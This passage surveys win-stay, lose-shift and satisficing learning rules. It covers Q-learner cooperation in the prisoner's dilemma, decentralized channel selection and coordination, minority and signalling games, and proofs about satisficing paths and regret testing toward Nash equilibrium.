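However, learning from samples is slow. Learners that updated after every round, with α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.98, were almost always cooperating in the end, but only after about a million rounds. Updating in batches cut this to around 100,000. Barfuss and Meylahn think Sandholm and Crites, who studied Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma in 1996, used too few rounds and too little exploration to see much cooperation.

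*Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also finds that two Q-learners act like WSLS players and maintain a high level of cooperation if they have a strong memory (a low learning rate, so old experience fades slowly) and give heavy weight to rewards in the distant future. Otherwise, they come to tolerate each other's defections and cooperation breaks down.

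Other learning methods reach cooperation less often. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated players who try small random changes to their memory-one probabilities and keep a change only if it raises their own payoff. The players compare exact payoffs, without sampling. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, only about 6% of 100,000 random starts ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. These payoffs are unfavourable to WSLS, which needs the benefit to be more than twice the cost. But most pairs did cooperate in the same game when one player instead aimed for a high combined payoff and a small difference between the two players' payoffs.

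### When exploration fades out

Economists study Q-learners partly because companies can use them to set prices, and cooperation between pricing programs is collusion, which harms customers. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learners with people in the prisoner's dilemma. They set T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and combined three values of R (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95). For each combination, they trained 1,000 pairs of programs with α = 0.15. The programs explored a lot at first and gradually less. Training stopped once neither program had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total.

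With the main settings, the programs cooperated in no more than 60% of rounds in any of the 12 games. In some games they failed to cooperate even though the value equations allow it. For example, at R = 40, WSLS requires a discount factor above 0.67 and Grim requires one above 0.4, so both are resting points at δ = 0.75. Yet the programs cooperated in only 0.35% of rounds in that game, compared with about 60% for people.

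Programs that learned to cooperate often played WSLS or tit-for-tat, and rarely Grim. Others learned (0, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates only after mutual defection. Kasberger and colleagues call this policy "win-shift-lose-shift", but win-stay, lose-shift also produces it when the aspiration level lies between R and T.

Learning can end at tit-for-tat or (0, 0, 0, 1), even though neither is generally a best response to itself, probably because exploration fades out. Two programs that both play (0, 0, 0, 1) alternate between CC and DD. Either could gain by defecting after DD, which would earn it T instead of R without lowering its later payoffs. But once they stop exploring, they never try this, and a low estimate for that action stays low. Two cooperating tit-for-tat programs likewise stop visiting the states in which their policy is a mistake. The Grim partner in Usui and Ueda's simulation prevented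 the learner from correcting its estimate in much the same way. Barfuss and Meylahn's learners never stop exploring, so they keep testing every part of their policies, which probably helps to explain why so many more of them reach WSLS.

More exploration increased cooperation only in some settings. Kasberger and colleagues repeated the experiment with exploration that faded much more slowly, so that random choices alone would try each action in each state about 1,000 times on average instead of 20. At δ = 0.95, the programs then cooperated slightly more than people when R was 40 or 48. At lower discount factors and rewards, the extra exploration mostly reduced cooperation. A program that explores more also has more chances to learn that defection is profitable.

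People cooperated more than the programs in all 12 games with the main settings, and significantly more in eight of them. The people who cooperated usually played tit-for-tat or Grim and rarely WSLS, while most of the Bern students played roughly like WSLS. People also learned to cooperate within a few games, whereas the programs started with no prior knowledge and needed vast numbers of rounds.

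Part of the difference in strategies arises because each program trained with a single partner, while people changed partners after every repeated game. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched the programs within larger groups, (0, 0, 0, 1) disappeared and Grim became common. The policy that two programs learn together may therefore depend as much on their long shared history as on the game.

These programs store their value estimates in a table, whereas many modern learning programs use neural networks to produce them. Kasberger and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hettich in which programs with neural networks produced results similar to those of table-based ones. That study used a pricing game, however, and pricing games have many possible actions, which makes it hard to tell whether the programs' strategies resemble WSLS.

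## Shifting only sometimes: coordination and channel choice from success-or-failure signals

Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma can infer their partner's move from their own payoff, but two wireless devices that share a pair of radio channels often learn only whether their own last message got through. If they start on the same channel and follow strict win-stay, lose-shift, both switch after every collision and collide again, forever, like the two drivers who keep swapping sides.

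The remedy is for each device to shift after a failure only with some probability α, much as Rational Pavlov players cooperate only sometimes after mutual defection. If exactly one device moves, the collision ends, and both devices succeed and stay. The chance of this is 2α(1 − α) per round, which is highest at α = 1/2. At that value the devices need two rounds on average, compared with about 5.6 at α = 0.1 or 0.9.

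With k channels, a device that shifts picks one of the others at random. The best α is then (k − 1)/k, which is also the chance of ending the collision in each round. Shifting with this probability is the same as picking at random from all k channels, including the current one, a rule known as win-stay, lose-randomize. The same α is best for two players who have to match each other, but their chance of success per round is only 1/k. With ten options, two players need on average about 1.1 rounds to end a collision and ten rounds to match.

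### Agreement across a network

Mihaylov (2012), in *Decentralized Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems*, calls the general rule Win-Stay Lose-probabilistic-Shift (WSLpS). It is meant for devices such as wireless sensors, which have little memory and cannot spare the energy to negotiate. In the basic problem, all players on a connected network must settle on the same one of k actions, such as a radio frequency. Each round has two steps.

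1. Every player picks a neighbour at random and gets 1 if the two are using the same action and 0 if they are not.
2. A player who got 1 keeps the action. A player who got 0 shifts with probability α to one of the other actions, chosen at random.

All players move at the same time, and each gets a payoff only from the encounter it starts. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary win-stay, lose-shift.

Universal agreement is absorbing because every payoff is then 1. No other state is absorbing, since a connected network with two actions in use must contain neighbours who disagree. If α is between 0 and 1, the players are also certain to reach agreement. Before then, for any action in use, some player who doesn't use it has a neighbour who does. With positive probability, this player meets that neighbour, fails and shifts to the neighbour's action, while everyone else stays put. After at most n − 1 such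 rounds with the same action, all n players use it.

Mihaylov calculates how long agreement takes by treating the process as a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next round depend only on the current state, which lists every player's action. A player's chance of shifting is α times the share of neighbours using a different action, and multiplying the players' individual probabilities gives the chance of moving from one state to another. Matrix algebra then gives the expected time to agreement. With n players and k actions there are kⁿ states, more than a million for 20 players with two actions, so the calculation works only for small networks. On small rings with two actions, the best α rises to at least 0.8 as players are added.

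Simulations with 100, 200 and 500 players gave similar results. Mihaylov tested a ring, a complete graph and two scale-free networks, in which a few players have many neighbours and most have few. With two actions, α = 0.9 was the fastest of the tested values on all four networks. With these settings, a ring of 100 players took a little over 1,000 rounds on average.

A shift probability of 0.9 works better here, although two players do best with 1/2. With only two actions, a player who shifts after a mismatch copies the neighbour. On a ring or a complete graph, any two neighbours who disagree are equally likely to copy each other, so neither action tends to spread. The players agree only when chance eliminates one action, and frequent shifting helps by making the number of players using each action fluctuate more. When two lone players mismatch, both fail and their shifts can cancel out,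 but in a large group most of those who fail have failed against different partners.

Players agreed faster on dense networks than on sparse ones, whereas WSLS players in the prisoner's dilemma take far longer on a complete graph than on a ring. In the coordination game, nothing pushes players back toward an even split, and a rough calculation gives about 1.4n rounds for n players to agree on a complete graph when α = 0.9. On a ring, blocks of agreeing players form, and only the players at the borders ever fail. A border that moves at random needs on the order of n² rounds to travel a distance of n, so the time to agreement should grow as n². Mihaylov reports linear growth on every network, but the averages leave out runs unfinished after 10,000 rounds, which probably makes agreement on large rings look faster than it is.

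More information did not always help. When players met all their neighbours at once and learned what share had chosen the same action, dense networks agreed only slightly sooner and sparse ones no sooner. Letting players see their neighbours' actions and copy the majority greatly sped up agreement in dense networks but slowed it in sparse ones. Players who copied the majority every round sometimes alternated between two majorities forever.

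The evidence that WSLpS beats other rules is weaker. *Simple Decentralized Algorithm for Coordination Games*, by Mihaylov, Tuyls and Nowé, says initial experiments suggest that WSLpS is faster than Q-learning, the highest cumulative reward rule (which favours the action that has earned the most so far) and win-stay, lose-randomize. The experiments covered ring, scale-free and complete networks, but the paper gives no figures. *A decentralized approach for convention emergence in multi-agent systems* (2014) also reports that WSLpS outperforms the best existing methods. Mihaylov is more cautious in his thesis, where he calls direct comparison with published algorithms difficult because their players interact differently. The comparison with win-stay, lose-randomize is the most reliable, because with two actions that rule is WSLpS with α = 1/2.

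### Agreeing on a code

In a Lewis signalling game, players have to agree on a whole code. The sender sees which of n states has occurred and sends one of n signals. The receiver sees only the signal and picks one of n acts. Both succeed if the act fits the state.

Such players can get stuck with a code that works only part of the time. Suppose there are three states, and the sender uses signal A for states 1 and 2 and signal B for state 3. The receiver answers A with act 1 and both B and C with act 3. They succeed in two thirds of rounds if the states are equally common, and neither can do better by changing alone. If the sender used C for state 2, the receiver would still choose the wrong act, and if the receiver changed its response to C, nothing would improve because the sender never uses that signal.

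Learners who add up all their past successes often end up in this position. In the standard model, each player chooses an action by drawing a ball from an urn, and adds another ball of the same kind after every success. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) reports that about 21% of runs fail to reach a perfect code with four states, and about 59% with eight.

In 2009, Barrett and Zollman studied learners who forget, including some who use win-stay, lose-randomize, and found that forgetting makes a perfect code more likely because old partial successes stop reinforcing bad habits. A perfect code is always reachable if, after each failure, the sender redraws the signal for that state and the receiver redraws the act for that signal. When two states share a signal, at least one of them fails, and the sender may then give it an unused signal while the receiver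 redraws the same act as before. Once every state has its own signal, the receiver can correct the wrong acts one at a time. After the players reach a perfect code, they keep it because it never fails.

Catteeuw and Manderick (2014) proved that players always reach a perfect code without forgetting if they use "win-stay/lose-inaction", a rule under which they change their behaviour only after a success and never abandon anything that has worked. They predicted that this takes about n³ rounds for n equally likely states, or 512 rounds for eight states.

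In *How signaling conventions are established*, Cochran and Barrett (2020) had people play signaling games with as many signals as states, with more signals than states, and with fewer. The results suggest that people tend to use win-stay, lose-shift "with inertia", meaning that after a failure they change only with some probability.

### Finding a free channel among many neighbours

Devices that need to agree can always do so, but devices that must differ from their neighbours can block one another. For example, four devices might sit at the corners of a square with two channels available, each interfering with the two next to it. Under a rule called Freeze, a device picks channels at random until its first success, then keeps that channel permanently. If two opposite corners freeze on different channels, the other two devices have no free channel left. WSLpS avoids this because a device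 that collides after a success treats the collision as a failure and may change channel.

In Mihaylov's tests on a ring of 20 devices and a five-by-five grid, WSLpS was about as fast as Q-learning. With two channels, it was also faster than Give-and-Take, in which players who succeed yield to the others. Each device knew what share of its neighbours it had avoided, which is more information than a success-or-failure signal gives. On the grid, the devices took longer with three channels than with two, although three channels allow many more solutions. With three channels, a device's neighbours can together use all three and be mostly successful, so none is likely to move soon.

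Duffy, Bordenave and Leith (2011), in *Decentralized Constraint Satisfaction*, solve a much larger class of problems using a single private bit of feedback for each variable. A constraint satisfaction problem has N variables, each with D possible values, and a list of clauses, each satisfied by only some combinations of values. In channel choice, the variables are the devices' channels, and each clause requires two devices within range of each other to use different channels. A device learns only whether all the clauses it takes part in are satisfied. It does not know the other devices' channels, or even how many devices there are.

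Their algorithm, Communication-Free Learning, gives each device a probability for every value.

1. Start with a probability of 1/D for each value.
2. Draw a value and use it.
3. If all the device's clauses are satisfied, set that value's probability to 1 and the rest to 0.
4. If not, move every probability a fraction b of the way towards 1/D.
5. Go back to step 2.

The full version has a second parameter, which sets how strongly a device avoids a value that has just failed. Duffy and colleagues set the two parameters equal in their experiments, which reduces the update to step 4.

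Under steps 3 and 4, a device that has been successful will probably keep its channel after one failure, but each further failure makes it more likely to switch. With 11 channels and b = 0.1, it stays with a probability of 91% after the first failure and becomes more likely to leave than to stay only after eight failures in a row. A brief disturbance is therefore unlikely to spread through a group of satisfied devices. If a new transmitter creates a lasting conflict, the search restarts without any announcement.

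Duffy and colleagues proved that the devices find a solution with probability one if there is one. For any chosen solution, every failing clause contains at least one device whose value differs from that solution. That device is dissatisfied, so it has a chance of drawing the right value. Devices that already have the right value either keep it or have a chance of redrawing it. N rounds in which all this happens are enough to bring every device to the chosen solution, unless they find a different one first.

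Their bound on the time says that, with a probability above 1 − ε, the search takes fewer than

N (D/b)^(N(N+1)/2) log(1/ε)

rounds. For colouring problems, in which neighbours simply have to differ, the exponent falls to 2N. The bounds rule out an endless search but say little about actual times, as a test with real locations makes clear. Duffy and colleagues took the positions of 81 Wi-Fi access points around a street corner in Manhattan and simulated all of them restarting after a power cut. Access points within 30 metres of each other needed different channels, those within 10 metres needed channels at least two apart, and those within 5 metres at least three apart. The general bound for this problem is a number with nearly 6,800 digits. The median over 12,000 runs was 21 rounds, and 95% of the runs finished within 98. At ten seconds per round, the median is three and a half minutes.

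Communication-Free Learning was also tested on random 3-SAT, a standard benchmark in which each clause requires at least one of three yes-or-no variables to have a specified value. Solutions become rare at around 4.27 clauses per variable. With 100 variables and up to 3.9 clauses per variable, its median time was close to that of WalkSAT, a well-regarded solver that knows which clauses are failing. Closer to 4.27, WalkSAT's times rose much more steeply. However, Communication-Free Learning can change every variable in a round, while WalkSAT changes one per step, so similar numbers of rounds and steps do not mean similar amounts of computation.

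Checco and Leith (2014) later sped up colouring in *Fast, Responsive Decentralised Graph Colouring* by changing what the devices remember, still without messages between them.

### When only one player is dissatisfied

The argument for Communication-Free Learning relies on a failing clause making every device in it dissatisfied. In other wireless problems, a device can be satisfied while it ruins another's connection. Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues (2011), in *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks*, study devices that each need a minimum level of service, such as a certain data rate, and gain nothing from exceeding it. A satisfaction equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every device gets its minimum level of service.

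Satisfying every player is a stricter requirement than Nash equilibrium. Suppose a satisfied player's payoff is 1 and a dissatisfied player's is 0. A player who cannot reach 1 by changing only its own action is best responding whatever it does. A Nash equilibrium can therefore leave someone at 0 even when another combination of actions would satisfy everybody. A rule that keeps dissatisfied players searching will not settle at such an equilibrium.

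Perlaza and colleagues use such a rule, in which satisfied players repeat their action and dissatisfied players redraw from all their actions, each with positive probability. They state that play reaches a satisfaction equilibrium in finite time if one exists, there are finitely many players and actions, and every player has a satisfactory action whatever the others do. They reason that every combination of actions will eventually come up. But satisfied players don't redraw, so some combinations may never come up. The following game meets all the conditions, and its cells show who is satisfied.

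| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 1 |
| **Player 1 plays C** | Player 2 | Player 2 | Both |

Outside the bottom right cell, exactly one player is satisfied, so only the other one moves. If only one player is at C, the other is satisfied and has no reason to join. Unless both players open with C, they never both play it. The stated conditions are therefore not sufficient, and a guarantee also requires that the players who have to move become dissatisfied.

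Perlaza and colleagues describe a related obstacle that they call a clipping action, which satisfies a player whatever the others do. In their example, two transmitters share a frequency band and each has 32 power levels. The second transmitter is always satisfied at full power, so it has no reason to change, but the first can then never reach its data rate and keeps searching without success. This happened in about 30% of trials. In most of the others, both transmitters were satisfied within 20 updates. A satisfied player could break the deadlock by changing its action when others have been dissatisfied for a long time, but it would need to know that they were dissatisfied, for instance from a broadcast bit.

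### When not everyone can succeed

Three devices within range of one another cannot all be satisfied with two channels, because at best one has a channel to itself and the other two collide. For such cases, Perlaza and colleagues define an ε-satisfaction equilibrium, in which the players choose at random so that each is satisfied with probability at least 1 − ε. If the three devices pick channels by coin toss, each is alone a quarter of the time, so ε is 3/4.

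WSLpS never settles here, but a low α wastes fewer rounds. A calculation over the possible states gives each device a long-run success rate of

(1 − α)/(3 − 2α),

which is 8% at α = 0.9, 25% at α = 1/2 and 32% at α = 0.1, close to the maximum of one third. With a high α, the two colliding devices often both jump to the third device's channel, and then nobody succeeds. The price of a low α is that one device keeps the good channel for longer, about 5 rounds at a time at α = 0.1 and 50 at α = 0.01.

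These three devices play the smallest version of the minority game. In this game, an odd number N of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Reents, Metzler and Kinzel (2000), in *A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game*, analysed what happens when winners stay and each loser switches with probability α. They measure waste by the average squared difference between the numbers of players on the two sides. Random guessing gives N, and the lowest possible value is 1.

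If α is fixed and N is large, too many losers switch at once and the majority changes sides every round. The average squared difference is then about

N[Nα² + 4(1 − α)]/(2 − α)²,

which is worse than random guessing. If instead α = 2x/N, so that about x players switch per round however large the group is, it is

1 + 4x + 4x²/3,

which does not depend on N. Here is what the formulas give for 1,001 players.

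| Behaviour | Average squared difference | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1,001 | 32 |
| Losers switch with α = 0.4 | About 63,600 | 252 |
| About one loser switches per round (x = 1) | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Losers almost never switch | Close to 1 | 1 |

Switching this rarely makes it slow to balance the two sides. From a typical random opening, about 16 players have to change sides, which takes around 16 rounds at x = 1 and 1,600 at x = 0.01. Switching also does little for the player who moves. When one of 501 losers switches, the other 500 become winners, but the player who switched is now in a majority of 501.

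*Global Optimization of Minority Game by Smart Agents* objects that real players do not know how many others there are and so cannot choose the right α. This is a serious problem because the rule's appeal is that it needs so little information, and a value of α that suits ten players causes large swings among a thousand. One response, described in *Evolutionary Minority Games*, is to let the switching probabilities evolve. Each player starts with its own random probability, and very small probabilities become more common as the number of players grows, which is the direction the formula predicts.

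### When the signal is wrong

A solution is absorbing only if success always registers as success. Suppose two devices have found separate channels, but each gets a false failure signal in 1% of rounds. They will sometimes leave those channels, collide and have to separate again. They spend about 1.1% of rounds in collision at α = 0.1, about 2% at α = 1/2 and about 9% at α = 0.9. The values 0.1 and 0.9 end a collision between two devices equally quickly, but a device with α = 0.1 usually stays on its channel after a false failure signal.

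The gradual update in Communication-Free Learning gives similar protection. With 11 channels and b = 0.1, a satisfied device switches channels after a single failure only 9% of the time, and the next success cancels the effect of that failure. If 1% of its signals are false failures, it leaves a good channel about once in 1,100 rounds.

Failures that go unnoticed at random do less harm and can even help, because they reduce the effective shift probability. Two devices that follow strict win-stay, lose-shift would collide forever, but if each independently misses half of the collisions, they separate in two rounds on average.

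The problem is more serious when a device can never detect a particular conflict. This happens with hidden terminals, which are transmitters that disrupt a connection although one of the devices involved cannot hear the other. The device that cannot detect the conflict keeps its channel, so only the device it disrupts searches for a new one, and there may be no free channel unless others move. *Learning-Based Constraint Satisfaction With Sensing Restrictions* (2012) shows that devices can still find a valid colouring with probability one, provided that the network of who can sense whom is sufficiently connected. Common wireless allocation problems usually meet this condition.

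## Whether staying when satisfied can always lead to equilibrium

A win can be defined loosely, as when a wireless device's message gets through, or more strictly, as playing a best response to the others' strategies. Under the stricter definition, if players who aren't winning keep searching, play can stop changing only at a Nash equilibrium. It is less clear that they can always reach one, because a player who is winning doesn't switch, even when this prevents the others from winning.

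### Paths on which only dissatisfied players move

Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 if the choices match, and player 2 earns 1 if they differ. If both choose heads, player 2's best response is to switch to tails. Player 1 then does best by switching to tails, player 2 by switching back to heads, and player 1 by switching back to heads, so both are choosing heads again. At every point, one player is dissatisfied, and that player's best response makes the other dissatisfied.

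The game's only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, which give each action a probability. Each player chooses heads with probability one half, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

The circle of best responses is an example of a best-response path. This is a sequence of strategy profiles (lists with one strategy for each player) in which satisfied players keep their strategies and dissatisfied players who switch must switch to a best response. A satisficing path keeps only the first requirement:

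if player i is best responding at step t, then player i uses the same strategy at step t + 1.

Dissatisfied players may switch to any strategy, even one that earns less, or keep their current one. Satisficing paths therefore include every best-response path and many others. Here is one that leads out of the circle.

| Step | Player 1's chance of heads | Player 2's chance of heads | Dissatisfied |
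|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Player 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | Both |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Nobody |

At step 2, player 2 chooses tails three quarters of the time, so player 1 would do better to switch from heads to tails. Player 2 would also do better by always choosing tails, which would win every round against player 1's heads. Since both players are dissatisfied, both may switch at the same time to any strategy, including their equilibrium strategies.

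If player 2 goes straight to the equilibrium strategy, the players still don't reach equilibrium, because player 1 then earns the same from heads as from tails and stays with heads. Player 2 would have to move away again to give player 1 a reason to change.

### A path exists in every finite game

In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024) proved that in any game with finitely many players and actions, every starting profile of mixed strategies has a satisficing path to a Nash equilibrium. With n players, the path needs at most n changes of profile. Earlier proofs covered two-player games and symmetric games, in which the players are interchangeable.

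It seems natural to look for an equilibrium by satisfying more players at each step. The proof does the opposite.

1. If some players are satisfied, look for a change by the dissatisfied players that leaves all of them dissatisfied and makes at least one more player dissatisfied. Repeat for as long as such a change exists.
2. If everyone is now dissatisfied, everyone may move. Go directly to any equilibrium of the game.
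3. If some players are still satisfied and no such change can unsettle them, hold their strategies fixed. The others then play a smaller game among themselves, which has an equilibrium of its own. Move them to it.

The path in the table uses steps 1 and 2. The prisoner's dilemma needs step 3 if one player starts by defecting and the other by cooperating. Defecting is a best response whatever the other player does, so the defector always stays satisfied, and the cooperator switches to defecting.

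In a talk of the same title, Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues (2024) give an example from rock-paper-scissors in which a player has to leave its equilibrium strategy for a while. Player 1 starts with that strategy, choosing all three moves equally often, while player 2 splits evenly between paper and scissors. Player 2 is satisfied, because every move does equally well against player 1's mix, but player 1 would do better with scissors. On the path to equilibrium, player 1 first copies player 2's mix. Both players would then do better with scissors, so neither is satisfied and both can switch to choosing all three moves equally often.

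Step 3 is the hard part of the proof. The satisfied players ("settled" players) had no reason to change before the others ("searchers") moved, but the searchers' new strategies could give them one. The proof uses a sequence of strategy profiles that converges to the searchers' new equilibrium, with every searcher still dissatisfied at each profile. The settled players must be satisfied at each of these profiles, because otherwise step 1 could have continued. The amount a settled player could gain by switching is therefore zero throughout the sequence. This amount changes continuously with the players' probabilities, so it is also zero at the equilibrium.

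It remains to show that such a series exists. Suppose it does not, so that at least one searcher is satisfied at every profile close enough to the searchers' equilibrium. Pick a profile w near the one where step 1 stopped, at which all the searchers are still dissatisfied and each plays every action with positive probability. Then consider the blends

(1 − λ) × equilibrium + λ × w

for small λ. Some particular searcher must be satisfied at infinitely many of these blends. That searcher plays every action some of the time, so being satisfied means that all of the searcher's actions earn the same. But the difference in payoff between two actions is a polynomial in λ, and a polynomial with infinitely many zeros is zero everywhere. The searcher would then be satisfied at λ = 1 too, which is w itself, where every searcher is dissatisfied. This contradiction completes the argument.

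Only an analyst who can see the whole game can construct this path. Step 2 requires finding an equilibrium, which is computationally very hard in large games, and the players have to jump to the same one together. The theorem shows that staying when satisfied does not in itself prevent players from reaching equilibrium. The rule is worth keeping because each player can check alone whether it applies. If everyone instead redrew their strategies until the whole profile was an equilibrium, each player would have to know whether all the others were best responding.

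### When players cannot mix

Many learners choose from a finite list of strategies and do not mix them. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues study satisficing paths under this restriction in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*. One of their games shows how the freedom to choose a worse strategy can help players reach equilibrium. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and player 1's payoff comes first.

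| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| **M** | 0 each | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| **B** | 0 each | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |

Both players earn 9 at (T, L), but they cannot get there from (M, C) if each makes only moves that raise their own payoff. Player 2 moves to R, player 1 to B, player 2 back to C and player 1 back to M, which returns them to (M, C). A satisficing path leaves this cycle if player 2 moves from C to L, which lowers that player's payoff from 1 to 0. Player 1 is then also dissatisfied and moves to T, so they reach (T, L).

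Players can find this route by chance. Suppose satisfied players stay and dissatisfied players choose among all three of their actions with equal probability. Starting from (M, C), they need 24 revisions on average to reach (T, L), after which neither player changes action again.

This kind of random search reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every finite game where each profile has a pure-strategy satisficing path to one. Yongacoglu and colleagues call such games generalized weakly acyclic. Because the game has finitely many profiles, we can choose a number of revisions k and a probability ρ > 0 such that, from any profile, the players reach an equilibrium within k revisions with probability at least ρ. The chance that they are still searching after mk revisions is at most (1 − ρ)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. If some profile has no such path, players who start there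 never reach a pure equilibrium.

Such profiles exist even in small games. Yongacoglu and colleagues' example is the game in which players who each wanted a minimum level of service failed, with its rows and columns relabelled. A satisfied player earns 1 and a dissatisfied one earns 0.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 each | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| **M** | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
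| **B** | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is (T, L). In every other cell, exactly one player is dissatisfied, and that player cannot reach (T, L) by moving alone. Therefore, no pure satisficing path that starts in another cell reaches (T, L).

Allowing mixed strategies removes this obstacle. Starting from (M, C), suppose player 2 switches to playing C a quarter of the time and R the rest. Player 2 is still dissatisfied, because playing only R would earn more against M. Player 1 is now dissatisfied too, because B would earn more than M. Both players may therefore move to (T, L) at the same time.

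A small change in the payoffs would also be enough, because the problem comes from ties. Player 1 earns 1 against L in every row, and player 2 earns 1 against T in every column. If (T, L) gave player 1 slightly more than 1, player 1 would be dissatisfied everywhere else in column L. Player 2 could then switch from C to L, and player 1 could switch to T. In general, a two-player game has pure satisficing paths from every action profile if, at some pure equilibrium, at least one player would earn less by switching to any other action.

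That condition is too weak for three players. Yongacoglu and colleagues construct a game whose only pure equilibrium gives every player a payoff of 9 and leaves any player who deviates from it worse off, yet no pure path reaches it from a profile at which exactly two players are satisfied. The dissatisfied player can always find a satisfying action, but switching to it makes exactly one of the others dissatisfied. One sufficient condition for larger games also requires that, whenever some players use their equilibrium actions, the game among the others has only one pure equilibrium.

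### Regret testing

With mixed strategies, random search may not reach an equilibrium even if a path to one exists, because each player has a continuum of strategies and a random draw has zero probability of hitting an exact equilibrium. Players who learn from payoffs also cannot tell exactly whether they are best responding. A practical rule therefore needs a small tolerance ε, so that a player is satisfied when no other strategy would raise their payoff by more than ε.

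The tolerance lets more profiles count as endpoints, because an ε-equilibrium requires only that nobody can gain more than ε by switching. But it also satisfies players sooner, which leaves fewer of them free to move. Paths still exist in two-player and symmetric games, but Yongacoglu and colleagues leave open whether they exist in every game with three or more players. Their polynomial argument fails because a player who is only nearly best responding may earn different amounts from the actions in their mixed strategy.

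Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, had already built a learning rule for two players that uses such a tolerance. They describe a man who draws each action from a hat of tickets, except when a telephone call distracts him and he acts at random. The proportions of tickets in the hat define his mixed strategy, and there are finitely many hats.

1. Use one hat for a whole "day" of s rounds.
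2. In each round, with a small probability, ignore the hat and choose an action at random.
3. At the end of the day, compare the average payoff from the hat with the average payoff of each action in the random rounds.
4. If some action did better than the hat by more than a tolerance, pick a new hat at random, giving every hat some chance. Otherwise keep the old one.

The gap in step 3 estimates how much more the player would have earned by using that action all day. This is the "regret" in the rule's name. The rule is completely uncoupled, and the player doesn't even need to know there is an opponent.

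Foster and Young proved that in any finite two-player game, and for any ε above zero, there are settings under which the players' behaviour at any sufficiently late time is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. With fixed settings, the players never settle permanently. An unlucky day can make a good hat look bad, and since neither player can tell when they have reached an equilibrium, they sometimes leave one. Longer days make such false alarms near an equilibrium exponentially less likely without increasing the number of days needed to find an equilibrium, so with long enough days the players spend nearly all of their time close to equilibrium.

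The hardest case is again the one in which only one player is dissatisfied. That player may draw a new strategy that is still unsatisfactory but makes the other player dissatisfied too. Both then redraw, and they may land near an equilibrium on the same day. This works unless one player has a strategy that is best against everything the other might play. In that case, the player eventually finds that strategy and keeps it long enough for the other to respond.

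The settings in the proof are far from practical. For a game with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, each player needs about 54,000 hats and a day lasts nearly 7 × 10¹⁷ rounds. These values are sufficient, but much shorter days might work. The proof also requires a smaller tolerance if a player has a strategy that is almost best against everything, so it does not provide one group of settings for every game. Players can avoid this problem by slowly tightening their settings during play, and their behaviour then converges in probability to the set of equilibria.

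Germano and Lugosi, in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, extended the rule to any number of players with two changes. First, satisfied players also redraw with a small probability, so the sequence of strategies is no longer strictly a satisficing path. Second, play goes through phases with ever longer trial periods and smaller tolerances. In each new phase, players search only near the strategy they held at the end of the last one, unless their regret is large. In almost every game, the players' mixed strategies then converge to a single Nash equilibrium with probability one. The exceptions are games with special payoffs. In those games, players can reach an ε-equilibrium of the original game by adding a small random amount to each of their own payoffs and playing the altered game.

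Part of Germano and Lugosi's proof anticipates the later existence theorem. They show that if the satisfied players' strategies do not belong to any ε-equilibrium, the other players have at least some fixed chance of making a satisfied player dissatisfied by redrawing at random. They also show that the time needed grows at least exponentially with the number of players and the number of actions. The players must also use the same settings and change phase together.

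Regret testing does not favour one equilibrium over another, unlike rules designed to find the outcome with the highest welfare. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, it leads to mutual defection.

### Why the impossibility results still stand

Two theorems by the economists Hart and Mas-Colell appear to rule this out. Both concern uncoupled rules, under which players may watch each other's actions but do not use each other's payoffs. Without that restriction the problem would be trivial, because players who knew the whole game could use a rule tailored to it and go straight to an equilibrium.

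Foster and Young describe both results. The first concerns uncoupled rules under which players adjust smoothly and without randomness to how often each combination of actions has occurred. No such rule leads the frequencies of play to a Nash equilibrium in every finite two-player game. The second concerns uncoupled rules that allow randomness but limit players' memory to a fixed number of past rounds. If ε is small enough, no such rule makes behaviour converge to an ε-equilibrium with probability one in every finite two-player game.

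The existence theorem is consistent with the impossibility results for uncoupled rules because it is not about such rules. One could write update rules that follow the theorem's paths, but these rules would depend on every player's payoffs, since a player has to know where the equilibrium is to jump to it. The jumps would also make the rules discontinuous.

Regret testing is uncoupled and escapes in a different way. A player's current hat may have been drawn at random long ago, so the last few rounds do not determine behaviour. The rule also guarantees only that behaviour is near equilibrium with high probability, which is weaker than convergence. Germano and Lugosi obtain convergence with probability one, but their trial periods and the memory players need both grow without limit.

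### Games in which actions change the state

In a Markov game, the players' actions affect a changing state as well as their immediate payoffs. A best response is a policy that earns the highest discounted total reward from every state. Players have to estimate this total from rewards that may arrive much later, and that difficulty is separate from whether a path to equilibrium exists.

Two-player and symmetric Markov games were known to have satisficing paths. Yongacoglu and colleagues used a version of this result to prove that their independent learners reach a subjective equilibrium in mean-field games, in which others affect a player only through the overall distribution of their states. For other Markov games, every step of the 2024 proof works except the polynomial argument. The value of an action in a Markov game includes later payoffs, which depend on everybody's policies, so the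 difference in value between two actions is generally not a polynomial in λ.

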